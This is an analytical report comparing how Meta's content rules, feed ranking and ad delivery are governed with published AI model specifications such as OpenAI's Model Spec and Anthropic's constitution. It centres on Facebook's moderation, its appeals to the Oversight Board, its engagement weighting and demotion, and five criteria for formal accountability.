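# Social media content rules, ranking and advertising as a precedent for AI model specifications

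## The platform systems and the AI documents being compared

Social media platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and YouTube carry what their users post, arrange it into a feed for each reader, and sell advertising alongside it. Over two decades, the companies that run them have written long public rules on what people may post. More recently, AI developers have begun to publish long documents on how models such as Claude and those behind ChatGPT should behave.

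In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, Carozza and Nossel (2025) urged AI companies to write more careful policies, consult outside experts in earnest and let users object to harmful answers. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up to review its content decisions. Most of their advice concerns rules about speech. But platforms also shape what people read by ordering the feed and placing ads, so any lesson from social media has to account for those too.

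### One post and three systems

Suppose a man films a colleague's botched presentation and posts the clip to Facebook with a cruel caption. Three systems affect what happens next.

Content rules are a platform's published rules on what users may post. Meta's are called the Community Standards. They run to roughly 80 pages by Carozza and Nossel's count, and they cover bullying, nudity, scams, terrorism and much else. Meta can take down the clip if it breaks the bullying rules. According to Meta's *Policies*, the standards apply to everyone, everywhere, and to every type of content, including content made with AI.

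Specialist staff set the aims of these rules. According to Meta's *How we update the Community Standards*, a Content Policy team based in more than a dozen locations drafts the standards. The team includes experts on hate speech and child safety, and people with experience prosecuting crimes. A separate Integrity team builds the technology for detecting violations. Facebook (2019) described a global meeting, held twice a month, where staff debated changes to the standards. Facebook (2018) reported that product managers, lawyers and communications staff also took part, and the company promised to publish the minutes.

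In this report, "content rules" include rules on behaviour, since platforms put both in the same documents and the same staff enforce them. The Carnegie Endowment's *How Social Media Platforms' Community Standards Address Influence Operations* (2021) compiled the standards of 13 platforms and sorted them into 154 policies. Those policies dealt with behaviour, such as spamming, harassing or hacking, more often than with the content of messages.

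If the clip stays up, a ranking system determines who comes across it. A ranking system is the software that orders and recommends posts for each user, usually by predicted reactions. Mosseri (2018), in *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat*, gave the basic recipe while he ran Facebook's feed:

1. The software gathers the inventory, meaning all the posts that a given user could see.
2. It collects signals, which are data points about the posts and the user.
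3. From the signals it predicts reactions, for instance how likely this user is to comment on the post or share it.
4. It turns the predictions into a relevancy score for each post.

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* describes how a lightweight model first cuts the candidates to about 500 posts. Other models then make the predictions, and the system scores and orders the 500, with some adjustment so that a reader doesn't get several videos in a row. The rank of the man's clip therefore depends on the reader. A workmate who comments on everything he posts may find it at the top of the feed, while a cousin who scrolls past videos may never see it.

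Many of those predictions concern engagement, meaning measured user activity such as clicks, comments, shares, time spent and return visits. In *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, Meta says it aims to show people content they will find relevant and valuable, and that its models help select what "you're most likely to engage with". Valuing content and engaging with it are different, at least in principle. For example, a cruel clip can draw angry comments from people who would rather not have seen it, and those comments count as engagement.

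The ranking system, like the content rules, limits problematic content. Meta predicts whether a post is problematic and demotes such posts, which means reducing their reach without removing them. A post might therefore break no rule and still reach very few people. The aims of ranking are set on the product side of the company by the managers and engineers responsible for the feed, a group that has included Mosseri.

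The third system is ad delivery, the platform's automated choice of which user sees which ad after the advertiser has set a target audience and a bid. Say a shoe shop's ad appears just below the clip. The shop did not choose this particular reader or the clip above its ad. According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, the advertiser names the result it wants and how much it will pay for it, and Facebook's auction then weighs the bid together with the probability of getting that result. A shop that offers more per sale can therefore lose the slot to a bank that offers less per new account, if this reader seems much more likely to open an account than to buy shoes. Control over the aims is split between the advertiser, which picks the result it will pay for, and Meta's advertising business, which designs the auction that determines who sees the ad.

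"Ad delivery" refers only to who sees an ad. Meta's Advertising Standards, which it publishes alongside its Community Standards, govern what an ad may contain, but an ad's compliance with them does not settle who sees it.

### Model specifications

A model specification is a developer's published account of how its AI model should behave. The two main examples come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in 2024 and the current one in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI calls the document "our public description of how we want our models to behave". Anthropic's document, *Claude’s Constitution*, is dated January 2026. Its named authors are Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, and its listed contributors include several Claude models.

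Much of each document covers whose instructions take priority. Three parties can instruct a model: the company that made it, a business that builds a product on it, and the person typing. Most writing on AI policy uses "developer" for the company that made the model, but OpenAI uses it for the business customer, which Anthropic calls an "operator". Below, "AI developer" means a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, and "business customer" means a firm that builds on its models.

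OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) explicitly ranks the parties. Rules at the "root" level come only from the Spec itself, and nobody can override them. System rules, which only OpenAI can set, rank next, followed by the business customer's instructions and then the user's. Guidelines rank last and are defaults that even a hint from context can override. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate voice implicitly lifts the default against swearing. If an online shop tells its customer-service chatbot to discuss only orders and a shopper asks it for help with an essay, the shop's instruction takes priority. If the shop told the chatbot to help someone build a bomb, the root rules would override that instruction.

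OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026 around five values, including harm minimization and honesty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and judged the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a division of labour in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, business customers direct their applications inside them, and users direct the work subject to both. This also fits the older scheme.

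Anthropic gives Claude the same three parties as "principals": Anthropic itself, operators and users. Askell and colleagues call this a "principal hierarchy", in which each party gets an appropriate degree of trust and weight. They rely more on judgment and less on fixed rules than OpenAI does, but they list a few things that Claude should never do.

Both companies use these texts in training. Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to write practice conversations and rank possible responses, and can then train later models on this material. OpenAI trains its models towards the Spec and also tests them against it. Alongside *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that attempts to cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible. Meta applies its content rules to finished posts, whereas an AI developer uses its specification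 to shape the system that will produce the answers. Both companies concede that their models don't yet fully match the text. OpenAI says it usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead.

Any OpenAI employee can comment on the Spec or propose a change, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final wording. Legal, policy and communications staff give input alongside researchers, a mix similar to the one at Facebook's policy meeting.

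The model specifications do not cover everything the companies offer. OpenAI states that the Spec "describes the model, not the entire product", and Anthropic wrote its constitution for its mainline, general-access models, leaving out some specialised ones. The specifications are also separate from usage policies, which set rules on what customers may do with a model. When Carozza and Nossel called the content policies of AI companies "paper-thin", they were referring to usage policies, citing about three pages for Meta's AI and just over 1,000 words for OpenAI's. The model specifications are far longer. Like the Community Standards, usage policies tell people what they may do, whereas a model specification describes what a company wants its own software to do.

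### The claim to test, and a yardstick for it

Social media platforms' content rules seem to carry much more formal accountability than their ranking systems and ad delivery do. Below, "the asymmetry" refers to this difference. The claim still needs testing and could turn out to be false for some platforms or years.

Testing it requires a fixed definition of "formal accountability". The five features below are this reference's own criteria, and no statute or standards body sets them. Each leaves a public trace, so an outsider can check for it without relying on a company's assurances.

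1. *A published rule.* The company has made public a statement specific enough for an outsider to judge a case by it. OpenAI sets a similar test for its own drafting: two readers should agree on whether an answer is clearly inside or outside the lines, with some room for judgment at the margins. An example is Meta's Community Standards, where each section gives a rationale and then lists what Meta does not allow. A broad aim, such as showing people posts they will value, is too loose to qualify.
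2. *Notice with reasons.* The company tells the person affected what it did and why. The man whose clip disappears receives a message that names the bullying rule. Carozza and Nossel point to a related duty in European regulation, under which companies must reveal which posts they take down and for what reason.
3. *Appeal.* The person affected can ask for a new decision from someone with the power to reverse the old one. The man replies that his colleague was in on the joke, a moderator looks again, and the clip goes back up. A personal setting falls short of this. A Facebook user who clicks "Show less" temporarily lowers the ranking score of a post and others like it, but the click gives the person who wrote the post no way to contest its rank.
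4. *Outside review.* People who do not work for the company examine its decisions, or the system that makes them, and publish what they conclude. The Oversight Board is the obvious example.
5. *Published measurement of compliance.* Someone releases figures on how closely practice matches the rule. Meta's Community Standards Enforcement Report is one case, and the chart that OpenAI published with its Model Spec Evals, showing compliance section by section, is another.

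The five features on this list depend on one another. A notice has little to cite where no rule exists, and nobody can measure compliance with an unwritten aim, so a system may score zero out of five because it has no published rule. The list also shows which features a system has, but little about their quality. Carozza and Nossel credit content moderation with real gains, but they also recall that whistleblowers exposed platforms for cutting corners and putting profits ahead of protection while those platforms had published rules.

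The problem that most affects the asymmetry is that the five features suit decisions a company makes one at a time, such as removing a clip. Ranking involves about 500 scores for a single feed, and users would not want a separate explanation of each. If the test required these explanations, ranking would fail by definition and the result would be worthless. A fair test has to accept equivalents, such as a notice telling account holders that the platform has cut their reach, or an outside audit of the whole scoring system. For ad delivery, the equivalent might be published figures on who received a given type of ad.

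### Two questions about AI developers

Whether the platform record helps predict what AI developers will do depends on why the asymmetry arose, if it did. If the cause was peculiar to social media, such as the volume of strangers' posts that somebody had to judge, the record has little bearing on a company whose product is a model. If the cause was how companies earn money or which decisions outsiders can see, the record is more relevant, because AI developers also have revenue to protect and systems that the public cannot inspect. In that case, one would expect published rules and review to cover what a model may say more than advertising or training on users' reactions.

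The comparison has limits. Carozza and Nossel note that content moderation deals mainly with what users may post, whereas disputes over chatbots concern what the company's own system tells the user. Meta can treat the man's clip as his speech and its own ranking of the clip as a separate matter. When a chatbot answers a question, the same model writes the words and selects what the reader sees, so it is unclear whether a model specification corresponds only to content rules or also to part of the ranking system.

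## How content rules are published, enforced and reviewed

### From upload to removal

Facebook's software checks the clip of the botched presentation before anyone at the company sees it, starting with a search for copies of known material. *The New Governors* (Klonick, 2018) described one tool for this, PhotoDNA, which converts each known image of child sexual abuse to a greyscale grid of numbers and looks for matches in new uploads. Meta also keeps banks of material that breaks other rules. When reviewers decide that an image or video breaks a rule, Meta can add it to a bank, and the software then removes every new copy, whoever posts it.

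When a reviewer mistakenly adds an image to a bank of banned content, software repeats the mistake by deleting other copies. In 2022 the Oversight Board took up a case in which Meta had wrongly banked a cartoon about police violence in Colombia, so its software kept deleting the drawing even though it broke no rule. According to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years, Meta has since built a detector for sudden spikes in such errors.

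The presentation clip is new, so it matches nothing. The next check is a classifier, software that estimates how likely a post is to break a given rule. If the estimate is low, Meta does nothing. If it is higher, Meta sends the post to a human reviewer, and if it is very high, Meta removes the post without human review. The Board asked Meta to publish the cut-off points. Meta has since explained more about its technology but has not fully met the request. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that newer systems caught over twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta ran those tests itself on a category it picked, and solicitation is probably easier to recognise than bullying.

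In January 2025 Meta said it would stop scanning for "less severe policy violations" and focus its automated systems on violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). Meta did not specify which violations it considers less severe, but one cruel video about a workmate probably qualifies, so it may stay up until somebody reports it.

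If the colleague does, a human reviewer has to decide without knowing whether the two men are friends. Jud Hoffman, who managed Facebook's global policy while its rulebook took shape, told Klonick that bullying reports often lacked this background. His team generally took a post down if the person it was about complained and was not a public figure, and under that approach the clip would come down. Hoffman was sure that some people abused this approach, and he still didn't know if it was the right call.

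When Meta thinks a user has broken a rule, it sends them a notice. Since 2024 the notice has named the specific rule, a change the Oversight Board had urged in half a dozen cases. If the violation is minor and the user's first, they can avoid a strike against their account by completing a short lesson on the rules. According to the Board, nearly 3 million people started the lesson in the three months from January 2025.

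### Appeals inside and outside the company

He can also appeal to Meta, which accepts appeals except where it sees "extreme safety concerns", according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. He can explain his case in a box for context that Meta added in late 2023 at the Board's suggestion. In February 2024 Meta received more than 7 million appeals against removals under its hateful conduct rule alone.

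If Meta rejects a user's appeal, the user has 15 days to take the case to the Oversight Board. In a letter (Facebook, 2019), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said he was creating the Board because he believed private companies should not make so many important decisions about speech on their own. He promised that its rulings would bind the company "even if I or anyone at Facebook disagrees".

Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), a committee of members has up to 90 days to accept or reject the case. If they accept it, a panel of five decides it, including at least one member from the region that the post mainly affects. The whole Board reads the panel's draft, and the Board aims to publish a reasoned decision within another 90 days. Meta then has seven days to put the clip back. It also has to look for identical posts in a similar context and, where it has the technical capacity, treat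 them the same way. If the Board adds recommendations, Meta has 60 days to respond publicly.

A case that used all of the time allowed would take more than six months, although Meta's Oversight Board also has a 30-day track for emergencies. Platformer complained in *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* that the Board takes "disappointingly few cases" and sometimes needs most of a year to decide one.

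The man's appeal would almost certainly end before it reached the Oversight Board. The Board looks for cases that can guide later decisions, and it has issued a little over 200 decisions, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* by Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026). Users filed 7 million appeals in one month under one rule, so the chance that the Board will hear any particular user's case is close to zero.

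### How the rules became public

The appeals and the outside review are less than ten years old, and the rules once fitted on a single page. Dave Willner, who joined Facebook's moderation team in 2009, told Klonick that the guidance at the time was a list of things to delete, "things like Hitler and naked people". His wife Charlotte, who had started a year earlier, remembered an even looser principle, which was to take down a post if it made you feel bad in your gut.

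Willner replaced the list with a draft of about 15,000 words. He wanted any two moderators to reach the same judgment on the same post, so he cut every word that relied on a moderator's feelings. He explained that moderators can agree on which photos show orange hats but not on which show ugly clothes. Under Hoffman's similar test for credible threats, moderators removed a post if it specified any three of time, place, method and target.

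Lawyers call this a move from standards to rules. "Don't drive too fast" is a standard, and a limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule. Rules are easy to apply and leave less to a moderator's whims, but they work badly in cases nobody foresaw. Klonick found the same shift at YouTube, where a one-page list in 2006 grew into a booklet of rules and exceptions. She attributes it to the growing number of posts, a more international set of users, and the companies' reliance on moderators with very different backgrounds. At Facebook, moderators increasingly worked for outside contractors.

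Facebook wrote its detailed rules mainly so that its moderators would agree with each other. The public Community Standards came later and drew on them. When Klonick published her study in 2018, the internal rules ran to over 80 pages. She concluded that platforms had "little direct accountability to their users".

Outsiders first saw much of the detail of Facebook's rules through a leak. CJR's *Facebook pulls back the curtain on what kinds of speech it tolerates* (2018) reports that the Guardian had published what it believed to be the internal rules a year earlier. The rules caused an outcry, partly because Facebook left up threats of violence against women and children that were not specific enough.

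In April 2018 Facebook published its internal enforcement guidelines. Bickert (2018), the company's head of policy, wrote in *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* that it did so to help people understand where it drew the line and to let outside experts suggest improvements. She didn't mention that the guidelines had already leaked, though the leak probably made secrecy seem less worthwhile. The same announcement introduced appeals for individual posts, at first only those removed for nudity, hate speech or graphic violence. Previously people could appeal only the removal of a whole profile, Page or group.

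Bickert said that the public text now closely mirrored the internal one, but the two differed in at least one area. In a 2025 case, the Board found that Meta's internal criteria for spotting hate-group symbols were much broader than its public explanation, so users could not know what Meta would remove. Meta promised to update the public version.

In May 2018 a group of civil-society organisations and academics issued the Santa Clara Principles, a short set of demands addressed to all platforms. The group asked companies to publish how many posts they remove and how many accounts they suspend, to tell each affected user which rule applied, and to offer an appeal to someone not involved in the original decision. The principles are not binding. They cover notice, appeal and published measurement, which are three of the five features of formal accountability.

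### What Meta measures

Facebook released its first enforcement report in the same month. The main figure in these reports is prevalence, the estimated share of all content views that were views of content breaking a given rule:

prevalence = estimated views of violating content ÷ estimated views of all content

Meta estimates the prevalence of forbidden content by sampling views and labelling what people saw. According to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), violent and graphic content made up 0.15% to 0.16% of Facebook views in the last quarter of 2025. Counting views makes sense, since a forbidden post that nobody sees does little harm. But views depend on the ranking system, so Meta can lower prevalence by demoting a post it leaves up.

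The figure also depends on who labels the content. Prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the same quarter, which Meta attributed to better training and review procedures. Meta now plans to use AI to help measure prevalence, which may make later figures hard to compare with earlier ones. Prevalence also counts only breaches of the current rules, so if Meta deletes a rule, the posts that used to break it drop out of the count.

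Prevalence measures the violating content that Meta misses. Meta started publishing global figures for mistaken removals only in 2025, when it reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted in a quarter. Even 0.1% of 100 billion items is 100 million. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a more useful number, enforcement precision, which is the share of removals that were correct. In the first half of 2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one in eleven removals on Facebook was a mistake.

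### What the Oversight Board can decide

Under its charter (Oversight Board, 2023), the Oversight Board can ask Meta for information, interpret its content policies, order it to allow or remove a post, and uphold or reverse a designation, such as one that puts a warning screen over a violent video. The Board must explain its decisions in writing. It has no powers beyond those in the charter, and its policy opinions are only advice.

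Ranking is not on that list, so the Board can order Meta to restore the clip but not to show it to anyone. The Board may not learn how widely a post spread. Under the bylaws, Meta "may" supply information on engagement and reach when the Board asks, but Meta can decline if it decides that the Board doesn't reasonably need the information.

Advertising is only slightly closer to review by the Board. The bylaws list ads among the things users will be able to appeal "in the future", but set no date. Such an appeal would presumably concern whether Meta was right to take an ad down, not which users it chose to show the ad to. Meta can refer other types of content to the Board, and Board members can comment publicly without a case. In an October 2026 statement from the Oversight Board (2026), the co-chairs criticised Meta for wrongly restricting the ad accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio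 Lula da Silva, during his election campaign. That complaint was also about enforcement, this time of Meta's fraud rules, and not about ad delivery.

The remit of Meta's Oversight Board has grown, and in 2026 the Board examined account bans for the first time. Bell (2026), in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, reported that the Board had "due process concerns" about the bans.

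Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust. Meta cannot take back money it has already given, and the trustees cannot remove Board members because of their decisions. But the Board's future depends on further payments. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that Meta added enough in May 2026 to keep the Board running through 2028.

Because the Board issues so few rulings, most of its influence comes from its recommendations. It has made over 300, and Yoshino and Lemos say that Meta has adopted about 75% of them in whole or in part, by the Board's count. By Meta's own count, it has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of 326, a less informative figure because it includes recommendations Meta has only agreed to explore. Neither percentage separates minor changes, such as rewording a help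 page, from changes that affect millions of posts.

One of the large changes concerned the Arabic word *shaheed*, loosely "martyr". Meta had told the Board that this word led to more removals than any other, because Meta treated its use near the name of a designated terrorist as praise. The Board advised Meta to stop removing such posts automatically. After Meta followed most of this advice, the Board's data team found 19.5% more daily posts containing the word among posts with over 50,000 views. The increase partly answers the doubt raised in *The Meta Oversight Board’s Human Rights Future*, a law-review article, about whether a body with authority over individual posts can make Meta more accountable or give users redress. Individual redress is still very rare, but a few cases have changed the rules for all users.

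### Separate treatment for prominent accounts

For ordinary users, Meta removes the post first and considers any appeal afterwards. Under a programme called cross-check, it left posts by prominent accounts up while extra reviewers looked at them. According to the Oversight Board, Meta wanted to avoid wrongly removing posts by high-profile people, or by people likely to take a mistake to the media or to senior executives. This makes some sense, since wrongly removing a post from a large account cuts off more readers. But including the second group suggests that Meta was also protecting itself from embarrassment.

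The extra reviews were slow, so posts that broke the rules stayed up for days, and some for weeks or months, including the period when they spread fastest. A whistleblower revealed the programme, and Meta then admitted to the Board that "a lack of governance" had let some users escape enforcement. In December 2022 the Board made 32 recommendations. Meta changed how it compiles and audits the list of accounts. It also reported that, for 90% of the reviews it opened in the first half of 2023, decisions took 96% less time than in the previous six months.

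Before the 2026 US midterm elections, Meta wrongly removed an Instagram account belonging to No Kings, a protest movement opposed to President Trump. The Oversight Board's co-chairs complained that it was unclear why cross-check didn't cover the movement's accounts. Meta blamed technical glitches, according to Combs (2026), in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*. Klonick records that Facebook gave the same explanation in 2016, when the live video of Philando Castile, whom police had shot, disappeared from the site for a few hours.

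### The rule changes of January 2025

The Board interprets Meta's rules, but Meta can change them without the Board's approval. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme, in which independent organisations assessed posts, and replace it with Community Notes, which users write. It also dropped its restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill and on calling women "household objects or property".

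Zuckerberg justified the change by saying that Meta's earlier efforts had produced "too many mistakes and too much censorship". PBS reported Meta's explanation that its fact-checkers had their own biases and checked too much. The complaint about mistakes may well be right, given how many wrongful removals the Board had overturned. But Meta gave no examples or error rates at the time. Because it began publishing precision figures only after the change, outsiders can't tell whether enforcement has become more accurate.

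The Oversight Board responded in April 2025, three months after the announcement, with 17 recommendations, including that Meta improve enforcement of its rules on bullying and harassment. Later that year, the Board agreed to advise Meta on expanding Community Notes beyond the US (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). Meta had already decided to replace fact-checking with Community Notes in the US before it sought this advice.

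### How content rules score

Meta's content rules have all five features of formal accountability, though each has a gap. Other platforms have less outside review, at least of the voluntary kind. Meta's Oversight Board had hoped they would join it or set up similar bodies, but it says none has.

| Feature | Present? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Published rule | Yes | Internal criteria have sometimes been broader than the public text |
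| Notice with reasons | Yes | Notices have named the specific rule only since 2024 |
| Appeal | Yes | Meta excludes cases with extreme safety concerns, and prominent accounts have had extra review before removal |
| Outside review | Yes, at Meta | Just over 200 decisions, and no say over rule changes unless Meta asks |
| Published measurement | Yes | Meta produces the figures itself, and the Board still wants public measures of how well election enforcement works |

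## How feed ranking works and what rules apply to it

When the Oversight Board orders Meta to restore a post, the post again competes for readers' attention. The average Facebook user has more than 1,000 posts a day to look at, according to Facebook (2021), more than most people will ever scroll through. The restored post's ranking score largely determines how many people see it.

### From candidate posts to a finished feed

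Most of the candidate posts the software gathers are new, but some are older. These include posts the user missed last time and posts the user has already seen that have since started a conversation among friends.

Before cutting the list of candidate posts to about 500, Facebook runs "integrity processes" on all of them to find posts whose reach it may want to reduce. Meta says it uses over 100 prediction models in feed ranking. They estimate how likely the user is to like the post, comment on it, share it or hide it, and how many more comments would follow if the user commented. Some predict whether the user would say in a survey that the post was worth their time.

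The software combines the predictions into one number with a weighted sum:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₖ × pₖ)

Each *p* is the predicted probability of one reaction, such as a comment, and each *w* is the weight the company gives that reaction. After the software ranks the posts, Meta mixes in recommended posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, then adds the ads.

The models learn the probabilities from users' past behavior. That data can't determine how much a comment should count, so people have to choose the weight. Facebook says it relies on surveys about what people find meaningful, and it also varies the weights by person, since some people express themselves through likes and others through comments.

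Suppose a reader has two candidate posts. Post A is a friend's photo of a new kitten, with a 10% chance of a like from this reader and a 1% chance of a comment. Post B is a neighbour's demand that the town ban bicycles from the high street, with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment. If a like is worth 1 and a comment is worth *w*, the scores are:

- Post A: 0.10 + 0.01*w*
- Post B: 0.04 + 0.03*w*

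The two posts score the same when *w* is 3. If a comment counts the same as a like, the kitten post scores higher, 0.11 to 0.07. If a comment is worth 30 likes, the bicycle post scores higher, 0.94 to 0.40. Neither post breaks a rule, and the reader's chance of reacting to each post is the same in both cases, so the order changes only because the company chose a different weight for comments.

### Meaningful social interactions

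In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing. He expected people to spend less time on the site as a result, but told investors that the remaining time would be more valuable, because "when you care about something, you're willing to see ads to experience it", as Fortune (2018) reported.

Another reason, which Facebook publicised less, was that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using the site. The evidence comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager, disclosed to US regulators and Congress. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) draws on them to describe the new metric, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI.

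MSI gave points to each interaction between users. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reported the scale for the first half of 2018:

- a like was worth 1 point
- a reaction emoji, or a reshare with no added text, was worth 5
- a reply to an event invitation was worth 15
- a "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30

A comment counted as significant if it had about five or more different words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

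Facebook measured the feed's success in these points and ranked posts to produce as many of them as possible. In the example above, these points would give a comment a weight of around 30, ten times the weight at which the bicycle post overtakes the kitten post.

Facebook staff settled the weights in a little over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries and learned that people cared more about who interacted with them than about how. Many users put a low value on having their posts reshared. The staff also used experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments to predict how much more people would post. So the weights partly reflected what would make users post more, which is different from what users would find meaningful. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told Metz that Facebook didn't seem to have asked people about the content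 of the posts or comments.

Within a year of the change, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the feed rewarded divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things white people are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many of them criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it. BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care did much worse. In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported similar complaints from European political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from 50% negative to 80%.

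This testimony has weaknesses, because BuzzFeed depended on traffic from Facebook and politicians have reason to blame software for their own attacks. But Facebook's data scientists, who could see the underlying data, reached a similar conclusion. They wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", which the new system weighted heavily.

Some of them proposed removing a boost for posts that were likely to collect comments and shares further down a chain of reshares, among people who might not know the original poster. Facebook removed the boost for civic and health posts in spring 2020, after tests showed that doing so reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on such changes, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the fix. According to her memo, he was open to testing this but would not launch it if there was "a material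 tradeoff with MSI impact", MSI being the company's measure of success.

### Repricing the angry emoji

Facebook changed the weights several times without telling users. In 2017, when a reaction emoji counted for five likes, the company told the news site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes". According to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to four likes in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 the company reduced the "angry" reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two.

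The weight of five applied to all the new emojis, as Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* pointed out, although the Washington Post's headline led some readers to think that Facebook had singled out anger for a bonus. Facebook seems to have wanted people to use a new feature, and more anger in the feed was a side effect. The company's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Executives had several proposals to reduce the weight but took more than a year to act.

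After this change, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook didn't fall. In this case at least, the feared trade-off between engagement and quality didn't appear, though it might with bigger changes. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes another leaked presentation, which reported that usage dropped immediately wherever Facebook turned ranking off.

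Staff also considered public relations when choosing the weight for anger. According to the July 2020 proposal, they had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". They evidently expected that they might have to explain the number, although no published rule required them to.

Facebook disputed the reporting. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that partisan divisions had been growing in the US for decades before the company existed. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, rejected the broader charge that Facebook ignored inconvenient research. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) argued that the drawbacks of some proposed fixes outweigh their benefits, so declining one doesn't prove indifference. That is true, and Facebook did adopt several of the fixes. But his reply gave no figures on the drawbacks of the ranking fixes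 Facebook had declined, so readers couldn't judge whether its choices were reasonable.

### Demotion and borderline content

A demotion lowers the score of one particular post, unlike the weights, which apply to every post. If Facebook halved the bicycle post's score, it would fall from 0.94 to 0.47, still above the kitten post's 0.40.

An average Facebook post had a score of a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist at the company discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. A demotion that halved a score of a billion still left the post at the top of the feed. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote, according to Merrill and Oremus. Software can therefore apply a demotion policy as written without affecting what people see.

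Platforms use demotion most for posts that come close to breaking a rule without doing so, which Meta calls "borderline" content. Its examples include sexually suggestive poses, gory images and speech that is nearly hate speech. Demotion appeals to companies because it lets them limit a hoax without deciding whether to ban it. Zuckerberg defended the approach by saying that Facebook's responsibility was to stop hoaxes from going viral. Leerssen (2023) argues in *An end to shadow banning?* that this has a perverse result, since people who stay just inside the rules may lose most of their readers without knowing it, while people who clearly break a rule can tell that their post is gone.

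Users call this shadow banning. It is hard to detect because a post's reach varies anyway, and a sudden drop could come from a demotion, a change in the weights or readers losing interest. Researchers can find some cases by collecting ranking data on a large scale, but ordinary users can't do this. Leerssen gives the example of YouTube, which began telling creators which of their videos could not earn advertising money. These notices let creators compare cases and organise their criticism, and many accused the company of inconsistency and discrimination.

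Facebook employees were divided over whether to be more open about demotion, judging by the titles and summaries of the leaked notes. One note proposed ways to tell users about demotions, and another argued that telling them wouldn't necessarily make the demotions seem legitimate.

### The Content Distribution Guidelines

In September 2021, the month the Wall Street Journal published its articles on the leaked documents, Facebook released its first consolidated list of the content it demotes. *Sharing Our Content Distribution Guidelines* (Stepanov, 2021) presented the list as a companion to the Community Standards. The list had 28 categories, according to *Facebook shares publisher dos and don'ts to avoid content demotion* (Tobitt, 2021). One was news articles with no named author, which publishers could easily check for and correct.

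The guidelines also cover posts that probably break the Community Standards. In December 2021 Facebook added suspected bullying and harassment to that category. If the classifier rates the clip of the botched presentation as probably bullying, but its confidence is too low for removal, Facebook can leave the clip up and show it to fewer people. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* says the size of the cut depends partly on the classifier's confidence and the poster's record, but gives no numbers.

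Meta publishes a log of changes to its *Content Distribution Guidelines*. It deleted the rule on articles without bylines in March 2022 because it had stopped demoting them. In October 2023 it deleted the rule on borderline content because it now demotes such posts according to each viewer's preferences. In July 2025 it removed fourteen guidelines at once, including those on sensational health claims, suspicious virality and posts by repeat rule-breakers. The log gives a reason for only one of the fourteen removals.

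Meta's original list of 28 guidelines is down to about four after removals, mergers and one addition. Meta may now demote fewer kinds of post, or it may have moved the same decisions into personalised ranking, where no published category describes them. Outsiders can't tell which explanation fits most of the deletions.

According to the log, Meta also corrected the guidelines in October 2024 to say that it had not used its demotion for fake accounts since 2022, so the public rule had been wrong for about two years.

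### Which kinds of ranking a rule can cover

Some scholars doubt that a law on demotion can work. Ranking always places some posts above others, and no post has a natural position in a feed, so it is unclear what a "demoted" post has lost. The legal scholar Rachel Griffin asked what level of visibility anyone has a right to.

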